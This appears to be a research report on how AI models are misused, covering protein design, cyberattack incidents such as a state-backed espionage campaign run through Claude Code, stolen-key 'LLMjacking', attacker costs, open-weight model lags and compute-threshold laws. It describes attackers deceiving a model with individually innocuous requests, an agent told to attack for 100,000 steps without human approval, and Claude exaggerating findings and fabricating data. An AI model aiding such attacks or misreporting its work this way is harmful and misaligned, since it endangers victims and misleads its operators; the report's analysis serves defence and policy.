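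General AI models may reduce the expertise needed to use the specialised ones. Lee and colleagues tested seven general models that could browse the web and run software. Many scored around 80% when asked which biological tool suited a given function, though all did worse when the question was part of a realistic project. They could also operate two of the tools, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data. Closed models frequently refused the riskier requests.

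In a single project, a specialised model can provide an ability that took relatively little compute to train, while a heavily trained general model can provide the skill to use that ability and use inference compute to try it many times. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that this combination lets a wider range of people use biological models and lets experts explore far more designs than before.

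### Protein designs that fail in the laboratory

In November 2026, OpenAI showed that a general model can do some of the design work itself. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports on small proteins designed to bind to five target proteins. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes through reasoning and code, and specialised models supplied the sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

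Laboratory tests detected binding in 35 of 322 designs, or 10.9%, including at least one for every target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The two experiments were separate, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that a general model's much broader training makes it better at this task.

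About nine in ten designs failed even after computer models had screened them. More inference could have produced thousands of further designs, but only physical tests could show which ones bound. Even a protein that binds to its target may not do anything useful.

A well-equipped laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of binding, 26 tests would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Large amounts of inference are therefore more useful to an organisation with such a laboratory than to a lone person who can test one design at a time.

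Success rates were much higher when the models only reworked existing proteins. 凤凰网 reports binding in 128 of 182 redesigned sequences from one set (70%) and 179 of 272 from another (66%). On a computer benchmark, an unreleased OpenAI model met the design criteria 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody had yet confirmed that advantage in a laboratory.

Laboratory feedback may become faster. GovAI expects that automated laboratories could eventually let models run experiments and learn from the data. People who controlled such a laboratory could then use extra inference compute in biology more the way hackers already do in cyberattacks, but would still have to pay for materials and equipment.

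## Incidents and what the misusers relied on

Real attacks show which models people misuse, how they get access and who pays for the inference, whereas experiments measure what a model could do for an attacker under conditions that the testers choose. Five cases of misuse from 2025 and 2026, all cyberattacks, have enough public detail to compare.

| Case | Model | Access | Who paid | Known outcome |
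|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Claude | Accounts with Anthropic | Not published | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Lone political hacker, spring 2026 | Claude | Stolen keys | Owners of the keys | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |
| Lone opportunist, May 2026 | DeepSeek | The developer's own service | Probably the attacker | No target fully breached by the AI |
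| Hijacking agent, summer 2026 | Any exposed model | Open servers, stolen keys | The model's owner | Caught by a decoy |
| Attacks using the PHP flaws, October 2026 | DeepSeek and Kimi, perhaps Claude | Not published | Not published | 24 firewalls breached |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed attackers using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them.

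People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic doesn't report the number of tokens used or their cost. It mentions only thousands of requests at the busiest times, at a rate of several operations per second. AISI's price of roughly $85 for 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, gives some idea of what this could have cost. One run of that size for each of the 30 targets would cost about $2,550. Even a hundred times as much inference would cost about $255,000, under 3% of the budget for a standard state operation on RAND's scale.

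The group was well funded and professionally coordinated. It built its own software to run many copies of Claude at once, but the hacking tools it connected to them were mostly free and public. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, so people had to check what it reported. A more reliable model would have saved them some of this work, which extra inference would have increased.

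The attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and each request looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic caught them because the activity went on for so long, and banned their accounts over the following ten days. Faster detection might have protected some of the victims. A higher price per token probably wouldn't have deterred a state, and a limit on training compute would have helped only if it had prevented the release of this version of Claude.

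### A month on stolen keys

In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counts 42 targets and at least 14 break-ins. The hacker took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, and built a search engine where anyone could look up people connected with the political movement.

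The campaign ran for a month, entirely on stolen access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and bill the usage to the customer's account. The hacker therefore paid Anthropic nothing, and the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. The owners might have ended the campaign sooner by setting spending limits or watching for unusual use.

This hacker got into a third of the targets, a higher share than the state-sponsored group did. But political parties and small media outlets may be much easier to break into than large technology companies. Anthropic argues that a year earlier, a campaign like this would have required many skilled people. But the hacker was not a novice, and used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw. Anthropic also says that in several of the most serious break-ins in its review, a person directed every step.

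Another group in the review, based in China and including two undergraduates, relied more heavily on sustained inference. It had Claude search for software flaws around the clock, and one automated search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. This fits the earlier evidence that finding flaws depends largely on how much someone spends on searching.

All the cyberattacks in the review used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. An attacker can do serious damage without the most heavily trained model available. But attackers might also have used the stronger models if Anthropic didn't restrict who can use some of them and hadn't added safeguards against cyber misuse.

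### DeepSeek and the break-ins it didn't achieve

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attacker in China who mainly used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. The attacker used DeepSeek's online service rather than running the weights privately, so the company could have refused the requests or closed the account.

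The attacker also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the same campaign. Unit 42 thinks the attacker settled on DeepSeek because it had the fewest restrictions. If so, OpenAI's controls protected its own model but didn't stop the campaign.

In a session on 7 May 2026, the model chose which software to attack, downloaded published exploits and tried them. It found 25,209 possible targets in China, sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but their configuration blocked the attack. More attempts against those three would not have helped unless the model had found another way in.

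Searching more targets might have helped the attacker. Unit 42 suspects that the model narrowed its search to save compute. Finding no usable target among 40 is compatible with a true rate of usable targets of up to about 7%, so a search of all 25,209 could still have turned up hundreds of victims. Inference compute may therefore have limited how many people this attacker could harm. The failures came from the settings on the targets, so they aren't evidence that a better-trained model would have done better.

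The attacker did the confirmed damage manually, obtaining data from three organisations and control over 11 other systems. The AI accidentally put the attacker's files on the open internet, where Unit 42 found them.

### Running up other people's bills

Criminals often use large language models at other people's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Sysdig, a cloud security company, says the practice emerged in May 2024 and that an underground market has since grown around it.

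*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on cases that Google's security business Mandiant handled in finance, retail, technology and transport. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves. Some criminals specialise in gaining access, while others pool the stolen accounts and resell access to them.

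According to Anthropic, ShinyHunters affiliates stole an access key from one victim and used it in attacks for about three weeks. During that time, they broke into a French retail chain and continued attacking a nonprofit organisation.

Other attackers look for models that their owners have left unprotected. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that the security company Symantec discovered with a decoy. The agent's operators mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their full instructions, which were to find new targets, break in and steal data for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. That is a hundred times the limit of 1,000 turns in Irregular's experiments.

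Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so nobody knows how far a real model would have got. A hijacked model could be anything from a small one on a forgotten test server to a leading one on a company's paid account. The owners could have prevented such theft by restricting access to their servers. Many people seem to be looking for unprotected servers, since the decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them probes for exposed models and files or attempts to use stolen keys.

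Attackers sometimes hijack computing power rather than an account with a model provider. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of installing an open-weight model inside the cloud systems of organisations it had already breached. The victims' systems supplied the computing power, and no model provider could see the requests. SiliconANGLE reports that in April another attacker used a stolen key to set up powerful AI chips at a victim's expense.

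Published weights matter much more here than they did in the DeepSeek case, because only the victim or its cloud provider can notice and stop the activity.

### Do high running costs keep poor attackers out?

When attackers steal inference, their own budgets no longer limit how much they can use. This weakens the argument that only wealthy attackers can afford a dangerous task that takes a great deal of inference. Ord made a version of that argument about open-weight models.

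At AISI's rate, the $100,000 that some of Mandiant's victims lost in a day would pay for nearly 1,200 runs of 100 million tokens. That sum is a hundred times the budget of a lone amateur on RAND's scale. The largest total, $1 million, equals the budget of a criminal group. A person with almost no money could therefore use as much inference as a well-funded organisation, at least for a while.

These are the worst cases that Mandiant described. No one has published how much of the stolen inference went into attacks, and the resellers' customers may have used much of it for other purposes. Attackers who buy stolen access from a reseller also have to pay for it and may be cheated. Anthropic found one group that advertised discounted access to Claude but gave its customers a different model and stole their login details.

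Stolen keys are also unreliable, because they stop working once the owner or provider notices, which may interrupt a long attack. So high running costs still make it harder to keep an operation going for months, but they may not prevent a shorter one. The three-week and month-long campaigns show that shorter operations can still do considerable harm.

Many attacks cost so little that the attacker could pay for access, so attackers may steal it more to avoid identification and account bans than to save money. Anthropic lists both advantages, along with the resale value of the keys. CTech, describing Google's findings, emphasises that attackers want to avoid paying for premium models. Thieves could get around tighter account checks by using stolen access that belongs to customers who have already passed them.

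Stolen inference does not necessarily give an attacker a better model. A Russian-speaking criminal group stole keys for several providers' models from an AI company and used them for further attacks, but it still wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Anthropic, the group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, all of which failed. The group evidently thought a better-trained model was worth the effort even though it already had stolen inference.

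Theft can let more people use a capable model, and use it more often, without changing the limit of what it can do. Controls on who can use the strongest models can still work if they also cover the companies that test those models or build products on them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before website owners could update.

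By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026). Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful uses of the flaws. Another company, Dream, had separately found 24 breached firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network.

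Most of the attacks on the firewalls took place on 23 and 24 October, so they had already happened when it was reported that no mass attacks had surfaced. The public learned of them several days later. They were still far smaller than the feared wave. The attacker, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, identified about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them down to 240 and got into 24. On 22 of those, the attacker only left a way to return. The attacker concentrated on the other two, which apparently belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

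Dream found that the attacker had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Claude Code. Greig doesn't say what the models did, so they may have written the exploit, helped to choose targets or done something less important. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports another break-in, at a European government body, and signs that the attackers used AI agents.

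Dozens of experts had said that most attacks using the PHP flaws would need an exploit adapted to the target, and Dream found one made for that type of firewall. The need to adapt exploits may be why mass attacks hadn't followed immediately. Finding a flaw with AI gives an attacker a start, but adapting exploits to many systems takes either skilled people or a model that is good at it. The emergency fixes probably helped too, since they protected owners who updated quickly.

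Claims Journal (2026) reported in May 2026 that Google had identified a criminal group that used AI to discover a flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems and to develop an exploit for it. The group planned to use the flaw in a mass attack, which Google said was blocked before it began. This was the first time Google had identified attackers using AI in this way. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, called the findings the likely "tip of the iceberg".

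### The attacks that nobody counts

Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Unit 42 learned about the DeepSeek attacker because the AI exposed the files, and Symantec found the hijacking agent because its operators mistook a decoy for a real model. More careful attackers may never be reported.

The missing cases could also mislead readers about which models people misuse. Anthropic can see when someone misuses Claude, but not what that person does with another company's model or with downloaded weights. A list of incidents reported by providers will therefore contain many attacks that used closed models, even if attackers often prefer open-weight ones.

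Anthropic also studied a larger sample, 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the ability to coordinate AI agents now separates dangerous attackers from less dangerous ones better than technical skill does. That may be true, but this sample has the same problem: it includes only people whom Anthropic caught, so it would miss attackers with enough technical skill to avoid detection. The company also says that the cases in its September review are unusually notable, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary misusers succeed.

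Providers that report misuse of their own models have reason to emphasise the attacks they stopped, and a dramatic account of what a model did can also advertise its abilities. Security companies that publish such findings sell protection against the same threats. Independent investigators can check some of the damage on victims' systems, but they usually can't see the provider's records of who used the model and how much.

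No token count is public for any of the five cases, so they can't provide an exchange rate between training and inference. Reports more often give the duration of an attack. CyberInsider reports Google's finding that one criminal used several AI agents to build and launch a large theft of login details in under six hours. Duration is a poor guide to inference, because a hundred agents may use a hundred times as many tokens in six hours as one agent does. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers increasingly running many agents together, which is making duration an even poorer guide.

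## Costs and open-weight models: who can afford dangerous uses

People who misuse AI models have to pay for inference unless they steal access keys and leave the bill to someone else. Researchers disagree about whether this cost keeps dangerous uses out of reach of people with little money. The question matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw them after release and the cost of running them may be one of the few obstacles left.

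### Two arguments about open weights

Ord argues that open and stolen weights become less dangerous as AI relies more on inference. In Ord's scenario, training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4, and developers improve their models by using 100 times more inference on each task. Someone who obtains the weights saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a cost that Ord says has been falling about fourfold a year. They still have to pay for the extra inference on every task. If the same ability had come from pre-training alone, the developer would already have paid for it, and each use would be cheap.

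Goemans and colleagues, by contrast, argue that extra inference lets open-weight models catch up with closed ones, so misusers may not need to jailbreak a closed model. In one of their examples, a Chinese model with only about 4 billion weights matched larger reasoning models, such as o3-mini, after researchers had it combine many of its own answers. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

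Both arguments could be right, because they compare different things. Ord holds the level of ability fixed and asks who pays for it, while Goemans and colleagues hold the model fixed and ask what more inference would add. They reach opposite conclusions about risk because they make different assumptions about price. Open weights become safer only if the extra inference costs more than most misusers can pay. Goemans and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and call the gains from inference highly accessible compared with pre-training. Misusers can easily pay for 2.5 times as many tokens but may not be able to pay for 10,000 times as many.

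In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht takes a position between them. Writing soon after OpenAI announced o3, Leicht expected expensive inference to reduce misuse in the short term, because the typical misuser would run a cheap local model but wouldn't spend heavily on computing, and the few companies with large enough clusters had good reasons to keep criminals out. But Leicht expected prices to fall before long, and worried that legislators would use the lull to write broad exemptions for open models.

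### What the weights are worth to an attacker

Developers of leading closed models rarely publish what a training run costs, but the amount of compute gives a rough estimate of the cost. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The table applies this assumed price to the training compute that Ruiloba Portilla uses for the two gpt-oss models, to Ord's rough values for a GPT-4-level model, and to a hypothetical larger run.

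| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10²³ | $0.8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | $7 million |
| GPT-4-level model | 6 × 10²⁵ | $80 million |
| Hypothetical larger model | 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion |

The real costs are higher, since these figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. Even at these figures, a criminal group with a budget of $1 million, as on RAND's scale, could barely train the smallest of the four models. A standard state operation, with $10 million, could just afford to train gpt-oss-120b, and only a top-priority state programme could pay for a GPT-4-level training run. Nearly all misusers therefore depend on models that somebody else has trained.

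Running a model costs far less than training one. AISI puts the cost of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so nearly a million runs of that size would cost as much as training the GPT-4-level model. A company with millions of customers can easily use that much inference. Ord's argument therefore works well for a rival company that steals weights to sell access to the model, but not for an attacker with 30 targets.

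Cost would limit attackers too if an attack needed far more inference. Ten thousand runs at $85 each would cost $850,000, most of a criminal group's budget. Nobody has shown that today's models could use that much inference effectively on a single target.

### The hardware for the best open-weight model

In early November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for anyone to run independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. The model uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). At the usual precision, the weights take about 5.6 terabytes to store. Rounding each weight to four bits reduces that to about 1.4 terabytes, still far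 too much for the graphics card in a home computer.

A misuser could rent the hardware instead. The compressed weights would barely fit on ten data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Two standard servers, with eight of these chips each, would also have room for the text the model is working on. At $3 an hour per chip, the two servers would cost $48 an hour. A lone amateur with $1,000 could rent them for about 21 hours, and a lone professional with $10,000 for about nine days.

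Most people wouldn't go to this trouble, because Moonshot also sells access by the token and the main advantage of renting chips is privacy. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) gives the price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

So far, at least in hacking, open-weight models have been cheaper to use than closed models of similar ability, although Ord expected heavy inference to make them unattractive to their users. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

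These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, and notes that the true cost of the compute may differ. It calculated the cost per task only from tasks that both models had mastered. An attacker could pay for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, but on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, DeepSeek's model didn't get as far on average as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The extra runs may not help if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

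### How many months open models lag

Even if an open-weight model is cheap, defenders have some time before it can do what the best closed models do. According to Epoch AI, the leading open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on a general index of ability since January 2026. The lag is longer in hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in October.

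Government testers have produced similar figures. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind in hacking, whereas open models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar to GPT-5.2, from the previous December, in overall ability, and to Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking. That makes GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking, whereas Epoch AI found a larger lag in hacking than overall. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind overall, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

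Much of this variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, even unintentionally, so the longer figure may be a better guide to an unfamiliar task such as a real attack. The gap can also vary widely between tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost level with the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only 31.5% on a test of rebuilding whole programs, where a closed model scored 65.0%.

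A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability if closed models have just improved sharply. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of Kimi K3 in July, three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. On ExploitBench, it failed to take full control with any of the 41 known browser flaws, while the leading models succeeded with an average of 20.

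But Kimi K3 finished the network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't block the attempts. If each attempt cost $85, a success would cost about $850, which is within a lone amateur's budget. This estimate is rough, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

By October, an open-weight model could also write serious exploits. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A lone professional could have paid for all six. We can't measure how much open models had improved by comparing these successes with Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench, because the two tests involved different browsers and different flaws.

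More inference evidently helped open and closed models about equally in AISI's tests, rather than closing the gap between them as Goemans and colleagues fear. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million, the open models still matched the same closed models as before. A misuser with an open model can therefore catch up only by using more inference than people with closed models do. The open model's lower price makes that possible on tasks where it has some chance of success.

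A developer can also weaken a model before releasing it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from its reinforcement learning. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, the model's score on the company's own exploit benchmark fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. The model kept most of its ability, perhaps because writing exploits depends heavily on general programming skill.

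### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

For the 2026 analysis, Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running a set of benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. This accounts for newer models that cost less per token but use more tokens. For each of several scores, Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model that had reached it so far and fitted a trend. The median trend was a 73-fold fall in cost per year. An average that gave more weight to the more precise trends was an implausible 32,000-fold, mainly because one trend began with o1, which was expensive and used many tokens. Without that trend, the average was 27-fold.

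This calculation includes only the tokens models write. An AI agent carrying out an attack reads far more than it writes, so its costs could fall at a different rate. The cheapest model with a given score on general benchmarks may also be worse at hacking than the expensive model it replaces.

Puri makes a more conservative comparison, between two OpenAI models. OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023, and about one-fifteenth as much for GPT-4.1, which came out about two years later and performs comparably on many benchmarks. The price therefore fell only about fourfold a year. But this comparison covers only one company's products, and a customer looking for the lowest price could have switched to another company.

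AISI's results allow a rough check on how fast the cost of hacking is falling. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 four months later at about 40% of the cost per task, a rate equivalent to a 15-fold fall over a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 five months later at about 1/45 of the cost. At that rate, the cost would fall around 9,000-fold in a year, which is hardly plausible. Much of the drop between those two models probably reflects a single switch to a company with very low prices.

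### A $20,000 search one year later

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview cost just under $20,000. The table shows what a search of the same quality would cost a year later if costs fell at different rates, and how long it would take for the cost to come within the budgets of a lone professional ($10,000) and a lone amateur ($1,000).

| Yearly fall in price | Cost after one year | Months until $10,000 | Months until $1,000 |
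|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | $2,200 | 4 | 16 |
| 27-fold | $740 | 3 | 11 |
| 73-fold | $270 | 2 | 8 |
| 900-fold | $22 | 1 | 5 |

Neither a lone amateur nor a lone professional can pay for the full search today, so the fall in price determines whether they can do it at all. If the price falls 9-fold in a year, the professional, who can now pay for half a search, could pay for four, but the amateur still couldn't pay for one. If it falls 73-fold, the professional could pay for 36 and the amateur for three.

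A criminal group could already pay for 50 searches. In a year, it could pay for 450 at the 9-fold rate or about 3,600 at the 73-fold rate, but it would probably run out of people to check and use the findings long before it ran out of money. A state gains least because its standard budget already covers 500 searches, and it would rather have a model that can find what nobody else has found.

In practice, the cost of the search falls in steps, when somebody releases a cheaper model that can do it. Until then, it can fall only through discounts on Mythos Preview itself. The search also becomes less valuable as developers fix the flaws people find. The volunteers who maintain a small program could run the search themselves for $270, before an attacker does.

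### Small models and cheap crimes

The best open-weight model needs a rack of specialised chips, but less capable ones don't. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card perform as well as the best models from up to a year earlier. A lone person willing to wait could run a model that capable at home for little more than the cost of electricity.

Puri's January 2026 study of small models examines what misusers could do with such a machine. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks. A model needed about a tenth as many weights as a year earlier to average 35%.

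Puri then estimated how much compute a misuser would need for disinformation, targeted scam messages, cloned voices and faked images. Puri based the size of each campaign, such as the number of posts or images, on real cases, then measured the compute needed to generate each item on an older Nvidia chip, the V100, and added up the results. One V100 or a high-end Apple desktop could handle nearly all of the campaigns. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more compute than the highest estimates required.

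The study assumed models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models of this size can run such campaigns successfully. Good benchmark scores may also exaggerate how useful a small model is. These crimes depend on sending many messages, each of which can be mediocre, so a small model's ability to commit them would be little evidence that it could break into a defended network or help someone make a biological weapon.

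Neither kind of compute is much of an obstacle to crimes like these. Puri also found that ordinary business and research tasks, such as transcribing calls and predicting protein structures, need more compute than the campaigns did. A compute limit low enough to stop the scams would therefore also stop much legitimate work.

### Harvesting another company's model

Distillation can also make the results of expensive compute cheap for others. A company buys a better model's answers, or gets them by deception, and trains its own model on them.

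Suppose a company buys one million model-written answers of 10,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, for a total of $250,000. Training a model that uses 104 billion weights per token on those 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which costs under $10,000 at the price assumed earlier. If the company then publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets whatever ability the model learned from the answers, without paying for the answers or the training.

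American companies regard this as a serious threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun to share information about Chinese competitors that harvest their models' outputs in breach of the companies' terms of service. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the companies have a commercial interest in stopping such copying whether or not it makes misuse easier.

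Distillation weakens Ord's argument about open weights, because one company can pay for long reasoning and train part of the gain into a model's weights, so that the model needs less reasoning. This is getting easier because, as Ruiloba Portilla points out, the cost of producing good reasoning for training is falling rapidly, although outsiders can't see how much of this reasoning developers use.

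A distilled model may lack some abilities of the models it learned from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at the hardest exploits. That would make sense if the models it learned from refused to write exploits, because Moonshot would then have had no such answers to train on. But Moonshot may instead have had less compute or less suitable training data, and the test results don't show which explanation is right.

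### Findings that others can reuse

Someone who wants the result of an expensive search may not need a model if another group shares what it found. If one group spends $20,000 on finding a software flaw and shares it with 99 others, the cost comes to $200 each, and the others need only enough skill to use it. A flaw in widely used software works against everyone who hasn't fixed it. Sharing is less useful for some other attacks. A route through one company's network is usually no help against another company, and someone who copies a laboratory protocol still has to do the laboratory work.

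Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, can affect even more systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other applied to a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

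*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, explains that others can easily check the HAWK attack. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the discoverers can send people the code to try. Recipients need neither Mythos Preview nor any of the inference used in the discovery. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed, and experts have to check it much more carefully.

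Later discoveries were more sensitive. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how much training or inference the work required.

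Secrecy matters here because token prices and limits on model access would not stop someone who already had the method. The secrecy may not last long, since two companies found weaknesses independently and both accept that adversaries could make similar discoveries. The lasting remedy is to replace the affected cryptography with newer standards that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish doing this in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Organisations that take longer will remain exposed to anyone who learns the method, although using it might still require a lot of ordinary computing power.

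## Laws and proposals with training-compute thresholds

Laws for the most advanced AI models apply once a developer has used a certain amount of compute to train a model. None of them limits how much inference anyone may buy. If someone misusing a model can make up for less training compute by running the model for longer, a model below the legal threshold could be as dangerous as one above it.

### Why regulators chose training compute

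Regulators want to identify potentially dangerous models before anyone can misuse them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best measure available for this. It rises roughly with a model's abilities, and a developer can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. One Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so 10,000 of them would take a little over five weeks to reach 10²⁵. Companies plan such runs well in advance and know the approximate total before they start. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets.

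A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at the chip rental price assumed earlier, and 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million.

A model's abilities and number of users track its danger more closely than training compute does, but regulators can't use these measures early enough. Testers need a working model to measure its abilities, and nobody knows how many people will use it until after its release.

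Heim and Koessler also thought that developers would find a compute threshold hard to evade, because a model trained with less compute is usually less capable. They were writing before OpenAI announced o1. Users can now recover some of that lost capability by using more compute for inference.

Better algorithms also weaken the threshold, even without extra inference compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that algorithmic improvements had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace continued from June 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act, until December 2026, developers now need about a tenth as much training compute to reach the same ability. A new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then match a mid-2024 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

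### Three laws and a revoked order

The United States introduced the first training-compute threshold in October 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a training-compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

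Three later laws use thresholds, and the table shows what developers must count under each. Synthetic data means text or other material that a model generates for use in training.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | In effect | Later training | Private synthetic data | Inference by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Since August 2025 | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Since January 2026 | Counts | Not mentioned | Doesn't count |
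| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | From January 2027 | Counts | Not mentioned | Doesn't count |

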